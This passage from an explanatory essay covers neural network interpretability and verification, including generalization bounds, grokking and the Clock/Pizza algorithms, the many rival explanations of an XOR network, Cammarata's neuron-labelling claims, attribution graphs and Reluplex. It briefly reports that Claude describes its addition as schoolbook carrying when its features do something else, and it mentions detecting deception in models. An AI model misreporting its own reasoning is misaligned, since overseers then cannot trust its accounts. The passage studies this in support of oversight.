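Researchers can now compute bounds of this type for language models. *Requential Coding* (2026) trained models of various sizes on 2 billion tokens (text fragments) and used a new compression method to measure how much information each model contained. As the models grew, both the guarantees and the results on test data improved, whereas a bound that counted parameters would have got worse. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* covers models given a further round of training by trial and reward. For these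 models, researchers need to compress only the changes to the parameters, because the original model is already fixed.

So the claim that people understand the mathematics was weaker in 2016 than it is now. But even a tight bound leaves out most of what a critic of black boxes wants to know, as the lender's two models show. With an approval threshold of 0.5, a model can divide the four kinds of applicant into acceptances and refusals in at most sixteen ways, so |H| = 16. With 400 records, the first formula gives a gap of at most 0.09. Each model misjudges 27% of its own branch's past borrowers, either approving people who didn't repay or refusing people who did, so its true error is at most 36%, with 95% confidence.

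The two branches get the same guarantee, but their models disagree about two of the four kinds of applicant. The bound limits how often a model is wrong but doesn't identify which function it has learned. It also covers only applicants who resemble those in the records. If the lender moved the Northtown model to Southtown, and the four kinds were equally common there, the model would misjudge half of the applicants, which is no better than chance.

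The bounds in *Requential Coding* concern the average loss per token, so they have a similar limit. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million would have almost the same average as one that never did. (Testing a model on held-out examples is a simpler way to get a guarantee about the average, and it has this limit too.)

### Why the course of training is hard to explain

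The mathematics of training also includes what happens between the first step and the last. Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" to mean that researchers don't understand how a network's weights evolve during training. They also don't understand the large-scale patterns that appear, such as how quickly training converges and what sort of minimum it reaches.

They borrow their explanation from the study of complex systems such as the weather. One can treat the list of weights as the state of a system, the update rule as the law by which it changes, and the training data as its environment. A simple law can still produce behaviour that is hard to foresee. The logistic map, which biologists use as a model of population growth, consists of a single formula:

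x(n+1) = r · x(n) · (1 − x(n))

With r = 4 and a starting value of 0.51, ten steps lead to about 0.53. A starting value of 0.52 leads to about 0.996. Anyone who has taken school algebra understands this formula completely, but hardly anyone could guess either result without calculating it.

Training a network involves feedback as well, because the right change to one weight depends on the others. Take a toy network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then multiplies the result by a weight b. Suppose the right answer for an input of 1 is also 1, and the loss is the squared error. If a is 0.5, gradient descent raises it when b is 0.5, leaves it unchanged when b is 2, and lowers it when b is 3. Usually b changes at the same time, in a way that depends on a. A person can work through two weights by hand, but in a deep network every update can depend on all the current weights, and each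 update changes the slopes used for the next.

Meteorologists can't measure the atmosphere exactly, so they can't be sure whether a bad forecast comes from bad measurements or a bad model. Machine-learning researchers don't have this problem, as Stein and Raidl point out, but they still often can't predict the effects of their choices. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a network converged from one set of random starting weights but not from another, although the two sets came from bell-shaped distributions that differed in a single number. There are few principled rules for making such choices, and developers often guess a setting and adjust it by trial and error.

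This is good evidence that knowing the update rule isn't the same as understanding training. It bears less directly on the finished model, because two networks with the same weights are the same function however they got them, as Søgaard's example of the lucky random draw shows. A defender of the argument from known mathematics could therefore give up on explaining training and apply the argument only to the finished model, where the formula and parameters are available and every operation is defined.

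### Physics and car differentials

The mathematics describes the finished model completely, so the argument depends on whether knowing that mathematics amounts to understanding the model. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to the relation between physics and machines. The laws of physics apply to everything in a car, including the differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds in a bend although a single shaft drives both. If someone asks how the differential works, a lecture on quantum fields may be entirely correct, but it doesn't answer the question because it doesn't explain how the gears fit together.

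The premise that anyone who understands a system's mathematics also understands the system is false as it stands. A good physicist understands the mathematics behind car differentials, stock markets and her own brain, but she doesn't understand any of these systems without studying them.

A defender could reply that the comparison is unfair. The physicist knows the laws but not where all the atoms are, and she couldn't do the calculation if she did. The owner of a network has all its parameters and a computer that can run it, and so can find out what the model does with any given input. But suppose the physicist also had a perfect atom-by-atom simulation of the differential. She could watch the outer wheel turn faster in one bend after another. To explain why it does so, or to predict what would happen if a gear lost a tooth, she would have to either run the simulation again or recognize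 that some of the atoms form gears.

The owner of a large network can run it and see that it refuses a certain applicant, but that run doesn't show whether the model would refuse everyone like her, or which difference in her circumstances would have changed the decision. More runs can answer some of these questions one at a time. A general answer needs a description at a higher level than the arithmetic, which the arithmetic itself doesn't provide.

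Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was a large calculation that its makers understood, like the program that Appel and Haken used for the four colour theorem. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's play. A neural network's operations are just as well defined as Deep Blue's, so having well-defined operations doesn't explain why Deep Blue was easier to understand.

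In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball accepts all the Mises Institute essay's claims about the arithmetic but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that researchers can measure everything inside a neural network with perfect precision, yet it still eludes rational understanding. Ball is also wary of strict AI regulation. He worries that lawmakers will demand explanations that nobody can give, and he expects rules that require perfect explainability to age badly.

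He draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is to carry out all the steps. A planet's motion is different, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a century without following it through every day in between. Wolfram suspects that neural networks succeed partly because they use irreducible processes, since training selects whatever works, whether or not people can understand it. If so, making networks understandable would also make them less capable.

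This conjecture may matter less than it seems to, even if it is right. A system can be impossible to summarise in full detail and still follow simple rules on a larger scale. Stein and Raidl mention the standard model of predators and prey. Scientists can't write down a formula for what happens to each animal, but they can describe the rise and fall of the two populations mathematically. Something similar may be true of networks, and Ball himself expects that engineers will make them fairly predictable. Researchers have to study trained networks to find out whether useful descriptions of this kind exist.

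### Understanding a system through its purpose

Others defend the conclusion that no system is a black box on grounds other than its mathematics. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, thinks that critics who call software inscrutable focus too much on how it works internally. People build a system for a purpose, choose one design over others, and decide that it is good enough before they put it to use. An outsider can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the builders rejected and how they know that the system does what they wanted. Kroll calls the understanding gained this way intensional, after the logician's practice of defining a collection by a rule instead of a list of its members. Extensional understanding comes from examining inputs, outputs and their consequences, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

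Since at least some of this is always possible, Kroll concludes that "no system is wholly inscrutable". When people affected by a system can't find out what they need to know, he blames the power of those who control it. When those in control can't explain why the system is adequate, he calls that malpractice. He compares software with aviation, where systems are also very complex. Aircraft engineers first state what must always be true, for instance that moving a cockpit control moves the right surface on the wing. They then design for it, perhaps by fitting several motors in case one fails.

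In Kroll's example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed people tend to have higher incomes and give them better scores. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the model, and she can do so without an explanation of its weights if "quality of clothing" is a listed input. But if the lender feeds photographs of applicants to a deep network, clothing is no longer a listed input, and the reviewer has to find out whether the network has learned to detect it from the pixels. She can't rely on the design documents for this, because the designers may not know.

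The reviewer could not use design documents to tell the lender's two small models apart either, because both branches used the same design for the same purpose. They would have to read the weights or test the models on some applicants.

Kroll concedes much of this. He writes that the mechanisms of learning technologies are generally difficult to understand, that there are mathematical limits on what anyone can find out by analysing software, and that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover how a system works. Information about a system's design usually exists, but the people who need to review it often don't have it. He still insists that inscrutability is a choice, which is fair in the sense that nobody has to use a neural network to decide on loans. But a lender that uses one can't make its weights intelligible just by choosing to.

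His argument about responsibility is stronger. A company that releases a model has decided that the model is fit for release, and calling it a black box doesn't excuse the company from giving its reasons. Those reasons will show what the company checked, though the model may have learned something the company didn't check.

Kroll agrees with the Mises Institute essay that software is not a black box, but he offers no support for the idea that knowing the mathematics is enough. He argues that publishing a system's code and data does not by itself make people understand it.

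### Variables with names

Neural networks have so far looked less interpretable than simpler models. In the lender's formula, w1 is the weight for a steady job, while a weight deep inside a network has no such description. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues in the post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this comparison makes the simpler models seem more interpretable than they are.

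His example is a small causal diagram. The season affects how often it rains and how often people turn on the sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery. The model looks clear, but a computer that runs it makes no use of the words "rain" and "sprinkler", and it would give the same results if someone replaced them with random strings of letters. With other labels, the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

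Wentworth concludes that the diagram seems clear mostly because of its labels. For him, interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world, and a label is only a claim that the connection exists. People are no better at checking whether a node called "tree" represents trees than at checking what a neuron in a network represents. He even suggests that the success of neural networks is lucky, because their lack of labels makes people's ignorance obvious.

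This is a problem for the argument from known mathematics even when the model is too small for size to matter. A student could learn all the mathematics of an unlabelled five-node diagram in an afternoon and still not know whether it was about pavements or sleep.

Some models may still be easier to interpret than others. One commenter on the post objected that the number of unlabelled parts matters. A model with five parameters can reasonably be called more interpretable than one with 5,000 for the same problem, since someone could work out what five parameters stand for. If the two models have a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the difference hardly matters because nobody can interpret either. The commenter suggested a more modest title, along the lines of logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

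Labels also differ in how much evidence supports them. The lender calls x1 "steady job" because the application form has a question about jobs and the software copies the answer into x1. Anyone who doubts the label can trace the answer from the form to the model. If the website has swapped two of the answers, as in the earlier example, the label is wrong but the mathematics is unchanged, and an inspector can discover the fault by filling in the form. The value of a unit in the middle of a deep network isn't copied from a form, so someone has to work out what the unit responds to by studying the network while it runs.

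## Finding out what a model has learned

The Northtown model had only three weights, each with a name, so reading them was enough to find out what it does. With a large network, researchers have to come up with their own descriptions of what it has learned, and they need a way to tell a good description from one that only sounds right.

A description of what a model has learned should predict the model's output on inputs that nobody has tried yet. It should also predict the effect of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's insides. And it should be much shorter than the list of parameters, since otherwise no one could use it. "Approve anyone with a steady job" meets all three requirements for the Northtown model. It matches the model's decision for every applicant, and it implies that if someone set w1 to zero, so that the job no longer counted, the branch would treat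 everyone alike. This is correct, because every applicant would then score 0.27. A perfect copy of the model can also predict the effect of an intervention, which a log of past decisions can't, but the copy is as long as the original.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a neural network's weights and activations to work out the algorithm it runs. Activations are the values that the network's units take for a particular input.

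### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers used 30% of them for training.

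The researchers knew everything about the training procedure because they had chosen it. The network had one layer, with four attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 parameters in total. They trained it with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.001 and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights toward zero. Every step used all the training pairs, so there was no random order of examples to record.

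At first the network only memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. There were so few pairs that the team could test every one, so they also knew what the network did, but not how it did it. A programmer would write one line of code that adds the numbers and takes the remainder, but the researchers found something quite different in the weights.

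The network places each number on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours instead of 12. The number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers sit next to each other on the clock face. With k = 14, each number sits 14 hours further round than the one before it. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and taking the remainder needs no separate step, because moving 113 hours round the clock leads back to the same point.

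The attention heads and the neurons combine the coordinates of the two inputs by the rules for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last step gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

A cosine is never larger than 1, and this one equals 1 only when c is the right answer.

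With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The right answer to 100 + 50 is 37, but at frequency 14 the answer 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 hours go almost exactly once round the clock. The network avoids this problem by using five frequencies and adding up the scores.

| Frequency k | Score of 37 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
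| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

(The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same.)

Nanda and colleagues then tested their description by altering the network. They had found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons' values with the values from the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.

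They also deleted the ten signals, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that the last step reads from the neurons. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

A formula with five adjustable numbers accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores, which is about as good as descriptions of neural networks get. The description is incomplete because 79 neurons fit the pattern less well, and the analysis took a lot of manual work for a network that does one simple arithmetic task.

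Once the description of the finished network had shown which frequencies mattered, the researchers could also measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network was already shifting from memorised answers to the circular algorithm, but its results on unseen pairs hardly moved, so a developer who looked only at those results would have missed the change.

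People may also miss an algorithm because they look for it with the wrong tool. Researchers had trained similar networks to multiply modulo a prime number, and these seemed to use a messier method that involved every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the analysis, which used frequencies suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. For example, modulo 113, 81 is 3^4 and 17 is 3^5, so their product is 3^9, which is 21. When the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, it shows that the network uses only a few frequencies, much like the network that adds.

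### The same sum done differently

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them don't use the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. They call that algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention makes possible. So they also trained a version with constant attention, which always mixed the inputs in the same proportions.

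This second network also placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right. But instead of adding the angles, it took the average of the two points, which lies somewhere inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their averages on one straight line through the centre. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the average is on, or which slice of the circle it falls in, and the researchers therefore call this algorithm the Pizza. Its score for an answer c is

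|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second part is the Clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The average of each pair is the centre of the clock, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A network can make up for this by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

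They confirmed the difference by checking which formula fitted the network's output. For each circle taken separately, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock's result should worry anyone who judges explanations by how well they fit. It is the wrong algorithm for this network, but if nobody had thought of the Pizza, it might have looked like a decent, slightly incomplete explanation.

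Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by adjusting how much attention they allowed. Other networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly in these experiments, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, and with two to four layers the share was around 10%. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those algorithms for later work. So an explanation of one network may not apply to another, even when both have only learned to add two small numbers.

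### One network with 45,000 explanations

Each of those networks seemed to have a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of the same network. They used a very small one, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that computes "exclusive or" (XOR). Its output should be 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

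There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logical steps. One is to check that A or B is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether A is on without B or B is on without A. Méloux and colleagues found 56 such formulas that are at most three steps deep. An explanation of the network should say which formula it uses and which neurons carry out the steps.

They used both methods that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the job without the rest, and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit consistent with the activations. The second is to start from a formula and look for neurons that behave like its steps when someone intervenes on them. They tried two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for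 each. In total, they found more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and most were incompatible with one another.

Two different descriptions of what a neuron computes can both fit all the data. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when inputs A and B are both off, 1 when only B is on, and 2 whenever A is on. If a researcher counts any value above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B". If she counts only values above 1.5, it computes "A".

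Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, presumably because fewer neurons could be interpreted in more than one way.

The authors acknowledge that it isn't clear how far this applies to larger models. A network with only four possible inputs provides very few cases to test an explanation against. The explanation of the addition network also had to meet a stricter standard than these did. It predicted the numerical values of most of the neurons, not just which side of a line they fell on. It also covered the whole output, whereas a circuit that works alone may not be what the full network relies on.

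Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network may not care which of several explanations is right, as long as they all work. But the choice would matter if the explanations led to different predictions for an input she hadn't tried. This can happen with a language model, but not with a network that has only four possible inputs, because she can try them all.

### Following one answer through a language model

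Nobody has described a large language model as completely as the addition network. Researchers have mostly explained particular answers or labelled particular parts.

Researchers have to decide which parts of a model to use in explaining it. Single neurons seem poorly suited to this, since many of them activate for several unrelated concepts. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, the storage of features in overlapping combinations of neurons, but Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis in large language models. Neurons that respond to several concepts don't prove it, because they can also appear when a model has enough neurons to represent each concept separately.

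Many researchers have acted on the hypothesis by training sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a related method to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. Its paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas become active and contribute to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

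The same paper looks at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the model combines the two. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. So a chatbot's account of its reasoning can be wrong even for a simple sum, and researchers can find that out only by examining the model's internal computations.

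However, each graph explains a single prompt, and the researchers said they got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features also come from a substitute that imitates parts of the model, so the graph leaves out anything the substitute misses.

Sparse autoencoders also do worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a rap verse that makes fun of interpretability methods. The notes also mention a broader complaint that advanced methods are often no better than simple data analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations in terms of ordinary neurons, the older unit of analysis, can be just as sparse as those in terms of autoencoder features. If so, researchers may be able to trace a model's answers without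 training another network first.

### Cammarata's claim

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons track one main concept and that researchers had misread the evidence to the contrary, some of which he had helped produce.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and decided that the neuron detects a pointed V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque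 after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases test his description, because one made up to cover cats and cars could easily have failed on them.

Cammarata thinks much of the remaining confusion comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one concept and adds others that develop from it. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a more recent language model, seemed to mix the letters "pr" with encoded web addresses and bits of Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

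In 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have just one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative directions separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%.

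Reactions varied. Dean Ball, who wrote in 2024 that neural networks might never be perfectly explainable and who now works at OpenAI, said the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. He is more cautious in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, acknowledging that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers such as Leo Gao thought the work was fine.

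Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, found the essay interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. This is a serious problem for the percentages, because a person who looks hard enough for a theme can often find one. With a sample of 500, chance alone could shift the 70% by about four points either way, but a stricter definition of "one main meaning" could shift it by far more. thezvi also warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since they don't measure the same thing. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and a technical paper with the details was still to come when the press reported on the essay.

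One could test the labels by giving them to someone who hasn't seen the neurons and asking her to predict which new inputs will activate each one. Good predictions would suggest that the labels describe what the neurons respond to. But even a correct label for every neuron would only list the model's parts, without explaining how they work together. Nanda told Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

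Cammarata thinks that understanding a network builds on itself, as in a crossword, because each neuron researchers identify narrows down what its neighbours could mean. No one has yet fully understood a large model this way. He suspects that it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out only the parts that matter for something like deception. He also suggests, in what he calls a highly speculative idea, that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what the field needs.

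### Eighteen neurons and the Lion King

The essay also describes an experiment on Qwen3-32B, which answers a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar", the name of the villain. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons connected with the film, the model's answer changed to "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. It was 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead. The group clearly affects the answer, but these results don't show whether removing only ten of its neurons, or a different ten, would have been enough to change it.

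Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied this in smaller language models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so he could try all of them. The questions had two steps, like the riddle. One required getting from *The Lion King* to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model answered only the first step. Across three families of models, this made the model favor the halfway answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect.

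The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz also found two non-overlapping sets of neurons, either of which could change the answer. This looks like a mild form of what Méloux and colleagues saw in their tiny network. A researcher who found only one of the two sets could mistake it for the only mechanism.

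Yavuz's other experiment shows that neurons can pass the standard comparison with random neurons without storing the facts being tested. He asked a small model questions about capital cities, with two options each, and found 12 neurons that mattered. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from a different question, almost nothing changed, because the neurons take nearly the same values whatever the question is. The model depends on their signal, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the signal has anything to do with particular capitals.

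This is one researcher's preprint about small models, and he did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. But controls matter in models of any size, because an intervention supports an explanation only if that explanation predicts the result and rival explanations don't.

### How far this research might go

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is among the optimists. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hopes for something like a brain scan that could reveal most serious problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie, before anyone relies on it. He thought researchers might have one by 2027. According to Hyperdimensional, developers could then turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, and watch a model in use for signs of trouble instead of guessing from its outputs.

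Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think explaining a neural network part by part is the wrong goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather or the brain, which people can't explain that way. A model can take up a terabyte, and a description a person could grasp would have to be millions of times smaller. They expect it would leave out too much. They would rather start with patterns across the whole network that go with concepts like honesty, and work down to smaller parts only as far as is useful.

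The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how much there is to explain, because a network can use a great many of them to do one simple thing. The addition network had 227,000 parameters, and its description fits on a page. But a language model has to learn an enormous number of unrelated facts, and a full description of what it has learned would have to include them. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that there is no short explanation of the whole model. There may still be a short explanation of how it does one kind of task, or of why it refuses certain requests.

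If Amodei's aim is to find problems, a partial explanation may be enough. A doctor doesn't need to understand the whole body to spot a broken bone. Showing that a problem is absent is much harder, because it might be in the part no one has explained. Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the founders of the field, has said that much of a neural network may turn out to be unobservable "dark matter". Even if Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B are right, the 2–4% of poles he can't explain would come to tens of thousands.

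### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who distinguishes proprietary black boxes from overly complex ones, thinks that in many cases people shouldn't build a black box at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that explanations added afterwards can't be fully accurate, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the person who depends on it won't know when. For example, the Clock formula correctly described three quarters of a network that used the Pizza.

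Her main evidence on accuracy comes from predicting crime. She and her colleagues took the Florida data that ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS and had a computer search for the best short list of rules. The list predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses far more information about each person.

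Anyone can read these rules and object to them. It seems harsh, for instance, to label every 19-year-old man a risk whatever his record. People can debate whether the rules are fair without first having to argue about what they contain, as they must with COMPAS's formula.

Rudin's explanation is that in many problems a large number of different models fit the data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She finds this most often with tables of data in which each column already means something, such as age or income. She reports that complicated methods frequently have no real advantage on this kind of data once someone has prepared the columns well.

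The Florida example doesn't show that simple models would match complex ones on problems where complex ones do very well. Both COMPAS and the short list get roughly a third of the cases wrong, so this may be a problem where no model predicts well and there is little for a complex one to find. Finding the best short list can also take a computer much longer than training an ordinary model.

The approach also needs inputs that each mean something on their own. A lender has such inputs, and by Rudin's argument it should have a good reason before replacing its three weights with a deep network. For images, the inputs are pixels, and no short list of rules about single pixels will recognise a bird. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by pointing to similar parts of earlier pictures, and these are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can check whether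 two beaks look alike, but a deep network still measures the resemblance, and nobody can follow how it does that.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar idea for neural networks, interpretability by design, in which developers choose an architecture that makes the features easier to find instead of untangling them after training. Nobody has yet built a language model this way that people can read like the Florida rules and that performs as well as the best ordinary ones. So a company that wants a chatbot can't yet follow Rudin's advice, though a court or a bank often can.

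## What can be proved about a trained model

Someone who can't explain how a network works may still be able to prove something about what it does. Such a proof always involves a specification, an exact statement of what the model must or must not do. Verification means showing that a model meets a specification. A model can meet one specification and fail another, so calling it "verified" means little without saying which specification it meets.

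The invented lender might ask whether its Northtown model ever refuses an applicant with a steady job. Only two rows of the lender's table cover such applicants, and checking both proves that it never does. The Southtown model fails the same specification because it refuses an applicant with a steady job and no home. That applicant is a counterexample, an input for which the model breaks the rule.

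Most networks take inputs that vary continuously, such as a distance or the brightness of a pixel, so testing even a million inputs leaves others between them untested. A proof has to cover those too. Verifiers, the programs that search for proofs, do this by handling a whole range of inputs at once.

A verifier is sound if its answers are always right, so when it reports that a specification holds, there is no counterexample. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is of little use, since a program that returns "unknown" for every question is sound.

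### A proof about two units

Take a small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Many neural networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method bounds each unit separately. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so their sum, y, is at most 2. This bound is correct but doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1.5. The method is sound but not complete, which means its bounds always hold but can be too loose to prove a true claim.

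The bound is too high because the first unit reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, while the second needs the opposite. A better proof splits the inputs into two cases:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1.
- If x1 < x2, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1.

There are no other cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds. If the specification had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the same split would have led to a counterexample, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

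Splitting works because each case fixes every unit as either on or off. The network then reduces to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can find its maximum. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

### Why verification is hard in general

Probably no method can avoid this growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that works on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

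Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each variable is either true (1) or false (0), and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. If q1, q2 and q3 are 1 or 0 depending on whether the three conditions hold, one ReLU is enough to check the clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

This equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. If a network adds up the results for n clauses, its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) So a verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n could solve every such puzzle quickly.

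This result is about the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Katz and colleagues built a verifier, also called Reluplex, that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a unit's input and output disagree at first, then repairs the disagreements one by one. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units, and a unit whose input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, needs no split. The researchers often found that once about 10% of the units had been split, the rest needed no splitting.

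### Aircraft that must not collide

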